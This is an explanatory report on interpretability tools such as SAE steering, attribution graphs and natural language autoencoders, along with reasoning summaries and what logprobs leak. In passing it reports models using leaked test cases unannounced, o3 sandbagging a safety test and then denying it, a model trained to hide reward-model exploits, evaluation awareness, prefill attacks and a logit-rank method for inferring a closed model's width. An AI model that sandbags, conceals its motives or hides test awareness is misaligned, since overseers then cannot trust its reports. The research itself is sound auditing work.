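To steer with a feature, whoever runs the model adds a multiple of its direction to the activation at one layer and lets the computation continue:

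$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. A related method, clamping, sets the feature to a chosen strength $c$ whatever it was before:

$$x' = x + \bigl(c - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i,$$

for a direction of length 1. In the two-number example, "Golden Gate Bridge" has a strength of 4.5. Clamping it to 9 turns (3, 4) into (5.7, 7.6), and clamping it to 0 turns it into (0.3, 0.4). That second result should arguably be (0, 0), but the sparsity penalty made the SAE underestimate the feature, so some of it is still there after the feature has been "switched off".

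The example also shows why steering one feature can affect others. Adding 5 units of "bridges" raises the reading for "Golden Gate Bridge" by 0.6 × 5 = 3, because the two directions overlap. When a dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers, its directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap. Every later layer then processes the altered activation, and nobody can calculate from the addition alone what the model will write.

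Large changes to a feature's activation can have odd results. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, and its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge" when they clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features shows what was present at one layer but not how the model used it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to show the steps between prompt and output. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a network of sparse features and holds the attention pattern fixed at its values for a given prompt. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. The graph shows these contributions as arrows running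 from the prompt through intermediate features to the output.

In the best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One path runs from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combine with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers checked such paths by changing the intermediate features and seeing whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. They said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph describes one token of an answer and takes an expert some time to read, so it would suit an investigation into a particular failure better than an ordinary API reply.

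### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. By its own account, it has hosted the world's first interpretability API since March 2024. Users can look up a feature's label and the examples that activate it most strongly, search more than 50 million features and other directions, and steer a model with them. They can also see which features their own text activates, or build an attribution graph. All of this works through both the API and the website.

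The platform's models are open-weight, ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 supplies SAEs for Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen Scope supplies them for Qwen models, and Anthropic helps fund the platform. None of the models listed is a flagship that Google or Anthropic sells only through an API.

### Golden Gate Claude and the Beta Steering API

In May 2024, a few days after publishing the research on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic gave the public 24 hours to try a steered version of the model with the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending $10 on the bridge toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge. The company called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The demonstration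 showed that the feature had a strong causal effect on a commercial model, but it was a poor example of precision because the model brought up the bridge in most conversations.

Anthropic also invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API. According to the sign-up form, testers would get access to "a subset of Claude's internal features", documentation and example code, plus a Slack channel if enough people were interested. They had to agree not to use the API in production systems or customer-facing apps, and not to use steering to bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor their use and revoke access at any time and for any reason.

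Few people seem to have gained access to the beta. In a summer 2024 talk, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, Anthropic's head of developer relations mentioned a few beta testers who were finding and clamping features (Albert, 2024). He hoped to offer access more broadly.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced what happened to the preview. The published features belonged to Claude 3 Sonnet, and an SAE works only with the model it was trained on. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists that model as retired on 21 July 2025, after which requests to it fail. The preview probably ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which case it had ended by then.

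Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents feature readings or steering as currently available to customers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for late September to early November 2026 announce models, billing changes and administrative tools, but neither feature readings nor steering. The API version Anthropic released on 21 October 2026 no longer accepts the numerical controls temperature, top-p or top-k, and the company advises customers to guide the model with prompts instead. Google's published feature dictionaries are for Gemma rather than Gemini.

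### Ember

Goodfire's Ember, released in December 2024, came closest to an ordinary commercial API for features. It ran Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on Goodfire's servers and accepted requests from software written for OpenAI's API. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, a claim hard to reconcile with Neuronpedia's. Early users included Rakuten and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

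According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could find features by searching the labels, by comparing two sets of example conversations, or by describing the behaviour they wanted and letting the Auto Steer function choose the features and strengths. They could save a set of changes as a "variant" of the model and load it again later. The inspect call returned the most active features in a conversation or at one token, and another call exported the activations as a table for use in other software.

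A customer could also make changes depend on what the model was doing. In Goodfire's example, the customer makes the model funnier whenever features for talking like a pirate are active, and stops the reply if their activation rises above 0.75. A business could use a similar rule to end a reply when a feature for medical advice became too strong. It would first have to measure how often the feature was active in harmless replies, for the same reasons that apply to a probe.

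One of Goodfire's demonstrations used a small decision tree to classify financial news as good or bad from three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was right 75% of the time. Goodfire doesn't give the accuracy of a simple alternative for comparison. If 60% of the sentences belonged to one class, a program that always chose that class would be right 60% of the time. Still, labelled features have an advantage over the weights of an ordinary probe, because a reader can see what the classifier relies on. Here, the reader can see that "partial ownership stakes" describes a topic rather than good or bad news, and might not work on another company's documents.

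Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, written a month before the launch, argues that features offer finer control than prompts. A customer can set conciseness to any strength, for instance, or let each user adjust it with a slider. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since a prompt can ask for 50 words or 150. Steering is more attractive for qualities that are hard to quantify, provided that the slider changes only the quality it is meant to control.

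Goodfire has deprecated the SAE demonstration and its API, according to a notice dated February 2026 at the top of that article, which gives no reason. The Llama 3.3 70B dictionary is still listed on Neuronpedia, so researchers who can run the model can continue the work. Customers who saved variants in Ember's format have to rebuild them elsewhere. Goodfire's newer commercial offering consists of tools for monitoring models rather than steering them.

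### Clarity

Guide Labs, a start-up, builds concepts into a model during training instead of training an SAE on a finished model. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens that, by the company's account, performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. In June 2026, the company opened Clarity, a chat platform based on Steerling-8B, as an invitation-only research preview.

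*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a panel beside each answer that lists the answer's most common concepts. Users can click part of the answer to see the concepts behind it and the most similar passages from the training data. As with citations, similarity doesn't prove that a passage caused the answer. Users can also search for a concept and amplify or suppress it. In one example, a question about African fauna produces an answer about land animals until the user amplifies "Marine Sea Life".

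Plant and Guo concede that a better prompt can often have the same effect as amplification, and they consider suppression the more valuable control. In their example, the model describes a computer scientist and assumes a man. Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" makes the text gender-neutral, and they conclude that users can have more confidence in the chatbot for hiring. That conclusion doesn't follow, because removing gendered words from a description doesn't test whether the model ranks men's applications above women's, and might only make a bias harder to notice. A better test would be to send the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, with and without the concept suppressed.

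### Anthropic's test of steering

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is still unusual for measuring steering on a commercial model. The researchers chose 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics. They steered the model with each feature at factors from −20 to 20 and tested its knowledge and bias with multiple-choice questions.

The model's scores on general knowledge and medical questions changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5. They fell sharply outside that range, which was the same for all 29 features. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what goes wrong. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with both "he" and "she". With "gender bias awareness" at 5, it wrote one sentence with "she" and added a comment on how many nurses are women. At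 12, it wrote about elementary school teachers instead of the nurse.

Within the usable range, steering often had the expected effect. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, and the score for age bias by 17%. Raising a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. (These political figures seem to be percentage points, since the researchers also describe a drop from 25% to almost nothing as a decrease of 25%.)

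Other effects were harder to predict. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't especially active in discussions of age. The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%, so a customer who wanted to change those answers and chose by label would have picked the less effective one.

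A feature's label may correctly describe what its activation means but be wrong about the effect of steering with it. This is partly because labels describe the text on which a feature is active. Adding the feature won't necessarily make the model produce more of that text, or take a particular side of an issue. A provider that offers both activation readings and steering would therefore need to test each feature separately for each use.

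The measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only 10 sampled answers. For a question the model answers either way half the time, the standard error is 16 percentage points, though averaging over many questions reduces it. They say log probabilities would have been more precise but would have taken significant engineering effort, even though they worked at the company that ran the model. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which could have changed how it understood the question.

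### Steering compared with prompting

The same researchers tried to produce the effects with prompts. They wrote five short descriptions of a person's views on abortion, from strongly in favour of abortion rights to strongly against, and five on immigration. They then asked the model questions about both topics.

| Prompts about | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 12.8% to 83.0% | 16.3% to 51.5% |
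| Immigration | 29.6% to 51.9% | 4.3% to 55.2% |

Prompts about abortion or immigration had large effects on answers about their own topic and smaller but substantial effects on answers about the other. Prompting therefore has off-target effects, as steering does. Some of these may occur because opinions on the two topics go together in the model's training data. Stronger wording also didn't always have a stronger effect, since the "generally anti-abortion" prompt produced more anti-abortion answers (83%) than the "strongly anti-abortion" one (68%). Still, if a sentence in the prompt works about as well as steering a feature, few customers have a reason to pay for the feature.

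A larger comparison favoured prompts more clearly. In *AxBench: Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford introduced a benchmark that tests whether a method can make Gemma 2 models write about a given concept while still following the user's instructions. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were not competitive. However, the benchmark rewards bringing up a concept on request, which prompts are naturally good at. A customer who wants to suppress something, especially when a user is trying to bring it out, might get a different result.

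Refusals are one such case. Goodfire said that Ember could greatly improve resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by turning up a refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak, without affecting performance, latency or cost. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusing made it turn down more harmless requests and do worse on general benchmarks. The two results are compatible if the steering switches on only for jailbreaks, so Goodfire's claim depends on how accurately Ember detects them.

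*Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, also found that steering reduced social bias more than prompting did in every comparison. The researchers computed eight steering vectors for biases such as age, gender and race. A steering vector is a direction computed from examples, without an SAE. The average improvement was 12.8% on the dataset that supplied the training examples, 8.3% on a second and only 1% on a third, so a customer should expect much of the benefit to disappear on unfamiliar material. The result supports steering, but it is weak evidence for the value of feature dictionaries, because the researchers found their directions without one, using less compute.

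Ronge and colleagues add that the effect of an SAE feature depends heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They couldn't test Claude, so they tested Llama 3.1 8B and assumed that Claude would behave similarly. Features from better SAEs for larger models might have more consistent effects. For now, a customer with a steering API would have to tune and test every feature for every use, which removes most of the convenience of steering.

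### SAE features against plain probes

Even if steering works poorly, customers might want feature readings for detection. The alternative is a linear probe on the same activations. In principle the probe has an advantage because it can use all the information in the activation, whereas a classifier based on features loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. But features might work better when there are few labelled examples, because the SAE has already separated out many meaningful concepts.

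Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested that idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 classification datasets. They made the task hard by using very few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers based on SAE features won on some datasets, but with so many datasets, some wins would occur by luck. The researchers therefore checked whether adding SAE classifiers to a toolkit of ordinary methods improved its results, and found that it didn't do so consistently.

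Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), that linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than SAE features did. The tests included kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. Training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then deprioritized SAE research but said it would keep SAEs as one of its tools. The monitors that Google later deployed on Gemini are probes on raw activations.

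The evidence is mixed. In a 2025 comparison of monitoring methods, Tillman and Mossing found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations when computing power was limited. Their method trains a classifier on the highest strength each feature reaches anywhere in the text, which suits brief signals in long texts. But Kantamneni and colleagues had seen the same apparent advantage and matched it with ordinary methods once they improved how those methods combined tokens. Goodfire's results for Rakuten also favour features, but they come from a vendor and cover one task.

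Some successes with SAE features are less impressive than they first appear. For example, a technique called SHIFT removes gender bias from a classifier of professional biographies by turning off the SAE features connected with gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too simple to validate the method, because features for particular tokens are enough to solve it. A company could probably get much of the same benefit by deleting names and pronouns before the model reads the biography.

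The argument continued into 2026 and remained unresolved. Ronge and colleagues conclude that current methods often aren't reliable enough for safety-critical use and that researchers should concentrate on predicting and controlling model output. Companies have nevertheless kept producing dictionaries for newer open models, while Guide Labs proposes not adding features to finished models at all. Goodfire's own work on reward hacking did not use an SAE. A plain probe is the safer choice for a customer who already knows what to detect and has a few hundred examples of it.

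### Finding behaviour nobody thought to label

Probes can't help a customer who doesn't know what to look for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results on SAEs concern known concepts, and that SAEs have a better record at finding unknown ones.

Suppose a company's support assistant gets poor ratings in 5% of conversations and nobody knows why. The company could take 1,000 badly rated conversations and 1,000 well-rated ones, record each feature's highest strength in each conversation, and rank the features by how much their strengths differ between the two groups. The top features might include "repeating the customer's question" or "promises of a refund", which nobody would have thought to build probes for. Staff could then read the conversations in which those features are strongest.

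Such a search produces many false leads. If the dictionary has a million features and none is related to the ratings, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will pick out about 10,000 of them. Repeating the test on a second set of conversations would reduce these to about 100. The labels also need checking against the text, because a feature's label may not describe what actually differs between the two groups of conversations. Once the company has found a real problem, it can collect examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

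The same approach can find faults in training data. DeepMind's team found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing accidental patterns, such as harmful examples that all share a style the harmless ones lack. Kantamneni and colleagues found such patterns with simpler tools, so even here an SAE may save time but isn't essential. Another inexpensive alternative is to have a language model read samples from both groups and list the differences, but it can read only so many conversations and may miss a pattern that is faint in each one.

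Customers of a closed model can already do this kind of search by running saved conversations through an open-weight model that has a public feature dictionary. The features describe what the open model detects in the text. They can show, for example, that badly rated replies promise refunds, but not what Claude or GPT-6 computed while writing those replies.

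## Reasoning summaries and written descriptions of activations

Written explanations are easier to use than a list of features and strengths, which someone still has to interpret. Customers of reasoning models can already get one kind, a summary of the working text that the model writes before its answer. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces another kind by turning an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic uses the method on Claude but doesn't offer it to Claude's customers.

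### What customers receive

No setting in Anthropic's API returns Claude's raw working text. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude 5 and later models omit it by default. Customers pay for the full working text whether or not they see a summary. Anthropic used to show more. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and Claude 4 models as returning summaries.

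Replies also carry the full working text in encrypted form. For example, when a coding agent pauses to run a test, the customer's software runs the test and sends back the result with the encrypted block. Anthropic's server decrypts the block so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The customer cannot read or edit the block. On the newest models, changing an earlier part of the conversation can make the server reject the request. Some recent Claude models may also refuse a prompt that asks for their internal reasoning in the reply. These refusals have the category "reasoning_extraction".

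OpenAI has a similar policy. It withholds the raw reasoning, provides a summary only on request, and may require an organisation to verify its identity first. It also returns encrypted reasoning for customers to pass back. The API drops this reasoning if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model mid-conversation. OpenAI calls this one of its safeguards against distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. Competition was already a reason when OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in 2024. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected that developers would no longer see how the model had handled their prompts.

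DeepSeek returns the reasoning text itself, as do OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show this text to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developers' instructions to the model.

Software that depends on summaries also needs to handle missing ones. In the OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini returned empty summaries whenever the customer chose the "concise" setting.

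### Why reasoning text is not a measurement

A reasoning model's working text is output, just as its answer is. *What Is Reasoning* describes the separation between the two as a learned convention, since the model is trained to write its working in a different channel. Activations are values the server used to compute the answer, while working text is a series of statements that can be wrong or incomplete. The text does affect the answer, because the model reads it while writing later tokens, but the answer can also depend on things that aren't in the text.

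A reasoning summary is one step further from the model's computation than the written reasoning it summarizes. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", and the summary of its reasoning is about 70 words long, mostly about whether to keep the answer brief or add some of the city's charm. The summary also describes the answer as a well-known fact, but it does not explain how the model retrieved "Paris", which happened in the model's layers rather than in its written reasoning.

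One way to test such text is to change the prompt and see whether the model's explanation mentions what changed the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number but never mentioned the reward. The researchers note that this behaviour is brittle, so the result doesn't show how often Claude leaves out such influences in ordinary use.

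Other researchers found similar omissions in 2025. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models used leaked test cases to solve coding problems without saying so. In a case it cites from Schoen and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and denied it when asked.

Summaries are still useful for debugging. If a summary shows that the model took "next Friday" to mean the wrong date, the customer can fix the prompt. But a summary that doesn't mention the leaked test cases is weak evidence that the model didn't use them.

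### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text from an activation instead of from the model's own account. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives one activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average rebuilding error:

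$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h).$$

SAEs and NLAs both rebuild activations, but an SAE uses a fixed dictionary of features, while an NLA can use any text up to about 500 tokens long.

The AR learns by ordinary regression, because its output is a list of numbers that can be compared with the original activation. The AV is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of the rebuilding error. If three descriptions produce errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

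Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the NLA had an error of 0.24, the FVE would be 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments, some NLAs degenerated into garbled text even as they got better at rebuilding activations. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the AV and AR on these lists first, which brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. This keeps the descriptions in English, but the AV begins by imitating another model's guesses, which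 the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

They also checked whether the AV and AR had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Editing a description provides a causal test. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break referred to a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. They then steered the model with the difference $\Delta$ between the two:

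$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, but the result shows that the description captured something that influenced the rhyme.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left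 the response in the original language.

In another case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A customer who received only the description of that one token could easily have concluded that the deception was planned.

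In the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted a transcript as showing recognition if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of recognition in 16% of tests for destructive coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

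Nobody can check these percentages against what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether they changed in the expected direction. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the figure, though several of the differences were within noise. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the figure, and steering it away lowered it. This is fairly good evidence that NLAs detect a real difference between conditions. However, the figure depends on the choice of 50 tokens. If each of the 50 descriptions had an independent 0.6% chance of referring to an evaluation, about 26% of transcripts would count. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA method found fewer signs of recognition than appeared in the model's own text.

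Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with other tools in an auditing game. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to conceal this. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools.

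That is a large relative gain, although more than 80% of the audits with an NLA still failed. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect habits to a motive and didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained documents about the reward-model errors, search alone worked well and an NLA gave no benefit. Agents that could also search the data from later training stages mostly searched that data instead, and an NLA did help them.

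### Invented details and missing information

NLAs often invent details about the text the model has read. One description of the rabbit couplet referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. In another example, the model read about Korean historical records, and the description named a work that the text didn't mention.

The training objective may partly explain such mistakes. A description that names the wrong work about the right dynasty can still help the AR rebuild roughly the right activation. The researchers tested this by deleting individual claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim increased the rebuilding error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but were too noisy to show which claims in a given description were false. The share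 of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not solve the problem.

The researchers trust broad themes more than specific details, and they trust a claim more if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They tested both rules on claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading that text. The rules may also work for claims such as "the model suspects a test", but the evidence doesn't establish this because there is no text to check those claims against.

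Descriptions can also leave out information. In the auditing game, an NLA trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the motive behind them. A model may also use some information that it can't express in words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, even though other interpretability tools can detect the trigger. They don't know how often this happens, so a customer shouldn't treat a harmless description as proof of a harmless model.

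### What is public

Anthropic has released its training code and finished NLAs for several open-weight models, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. A comment in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone who runs one of these models can use its NLA to inspect it. Anthropic has not released its NLAs for Claude, but says it will keep using them in its audits. Outsiders can't train one for Claude because training requires Claude's activations and starts from copies of the model.

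Cost would limit any commercial version. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so the AV would have to write about 500,000 tokens to describe every token of a 1,000-token answer. A provider could more reasonably let customers choose a few tokens to have described, such as the last one before a refusal or a tool call.

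Customers might prefer to ask specific questions, such as whether the model took the user for a child. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs to answer questions about activations, but rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. These models also hallucinated confidently and could guess a plausible answer from the question itself. A simpler training method was often about as good, so an NLA isn't yet the most practical starting point for a service that answers such questions.

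### Whether descriptions reveal more than questions do

Any paid service would have to compete with simply asking the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA for checking whether a model recognized a test. If a customer asks afterwards, "Was that a test?", the model can reread the conversation and notice clues it missed while answering. It might also answer dishonestly. The AV, by contrast, sees only one activation and is rewarded in training for describing it fully. Both arguments are sensible, but the researchers describe the first as speculation and don't report a direct comparison with follow-up questions.

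A more basic concern is that a description may contain nothing beyond the prompt, which the customer already has. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested this on two older methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model without training the model further, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about all the activations from a layer. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, the researchers gave the same kind of model the original text and no activations.

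| What the answering model received | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 64% | 68% |
| Activations from a whole layer (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| A single activation (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |

On average, neither method was more accurate than reading the text. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from a layer's activations and asked an ordinary Llama the same questions about the reconstruction. Llama's accuracy, averaged over the six types of fact, was again 64%. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method extracts anything from the activations except the prompt.

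In further experiments, a describing model given knowledge that the target model lacked often answered from that knowledge, so a description can attribute a fact to a model that doesn't know it. Descriptions also worked badly across model families. When Ministral used LIT to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% when Llama read its own.

The study didn't test NLAs, whose AV starts as a copy of the target model and so has the same initial knowledge, but some of the criticism still applies to them. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% during training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their classification tasks. Their auditing game is better evidence that NLAs add information beyond the text, because the motive wasn't in the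 prompt.

Cywiński and colleagues trained three models to deny or conceal certain information, so that asking for it directly should fail. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was of a particular gender. A small language model acting as an auditor then tried to guess each secret using different tools.

SAE features and the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into likely next tokens, both consistently helped. But methods based on prefill attacks did best in all three settings, and they require no internal signals. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. Anthropic blocks prefilled replies on Claude 4.6 and later models, so customers using those models have lost one of the strongest black-box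 methods and have no white-box method to replace it.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of using an interpretability tool from the benefit of asking the model to explain itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from 10 pieces of information, using hidden rules that each depended on only one to four of those pieces. For example, a model deciding whether to violate a safety policy might consider only whether logging was off and how risky the action was. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant information.

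An AI agent saw 10 decisions from each model and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases. In some runs it also received the model's explanation, and in others the output of one interpretability tool. When the explanations were truthful, they helped the agent at least as much as any tool did. When they were missing or false, gradient-based attributions improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

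Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new case, $Y$ the decision on it and $W$ the tool's output. Even with the best possible use of all this information, the gain in accuracy from $W$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision once everything else is known. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, while an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision contains 0.693. If the explanation already determines the decision, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

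The results also suggest why the tools differed. Every prompt contains all 10 pieces of information, so a tool that shows what the model represents will mostly show all 10, while a gradient shows which of them would change the decision. Tools that read representations are better suited to finding a word hidden in a model's activations, like those Cywiński and colleagues looked for, than to identifying which information affects a decision.

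Pando used small models and gave the agent 10 randomly chosen cases. An API customer can send many more and choose them, for example by changing one piece of information at a time, which reveals much of what a gradient would. Pando came out a month before the NLA paper and didn't include NLAs. Its results imply that a description is most valuable when the model's own explanation is missing or false, but customers usually don't know when that is the case. They can easily find some of those cases by changing the prompt. If a lender's model refuses more applicants when the lender changes their postcodes, but its explanations mention only income, the lender has reason to look further, even without access to the model's internals.

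## What internal signals give away

Every signal described so far can reveal more than the customer asked about. Logprobs contain clues to the size of the provider's model and can help a competitor copy it. A stored activation can be enough to reconstruct the prompt that produced it.

### The width of the model

The last step before the softmax multiplies the final activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits:

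$$z = Wh.$$

$W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in $h$. The length of $h$ is the model's width, which is 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a secret in most closed models. Consider a toy model with five tokens and a width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). An outsider can't see these vectors, but the API returns the logits:

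| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Twice row A plus row B gives the first two logits of row C, because 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The same combination must also give the other three logits (10, 5 and 0), because any pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by $W$ preserves combinations. If the width were three, the last three logits would generally not match. The outsider can therefore find the width by collecting rows until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent rows, called the rank, equals the width.

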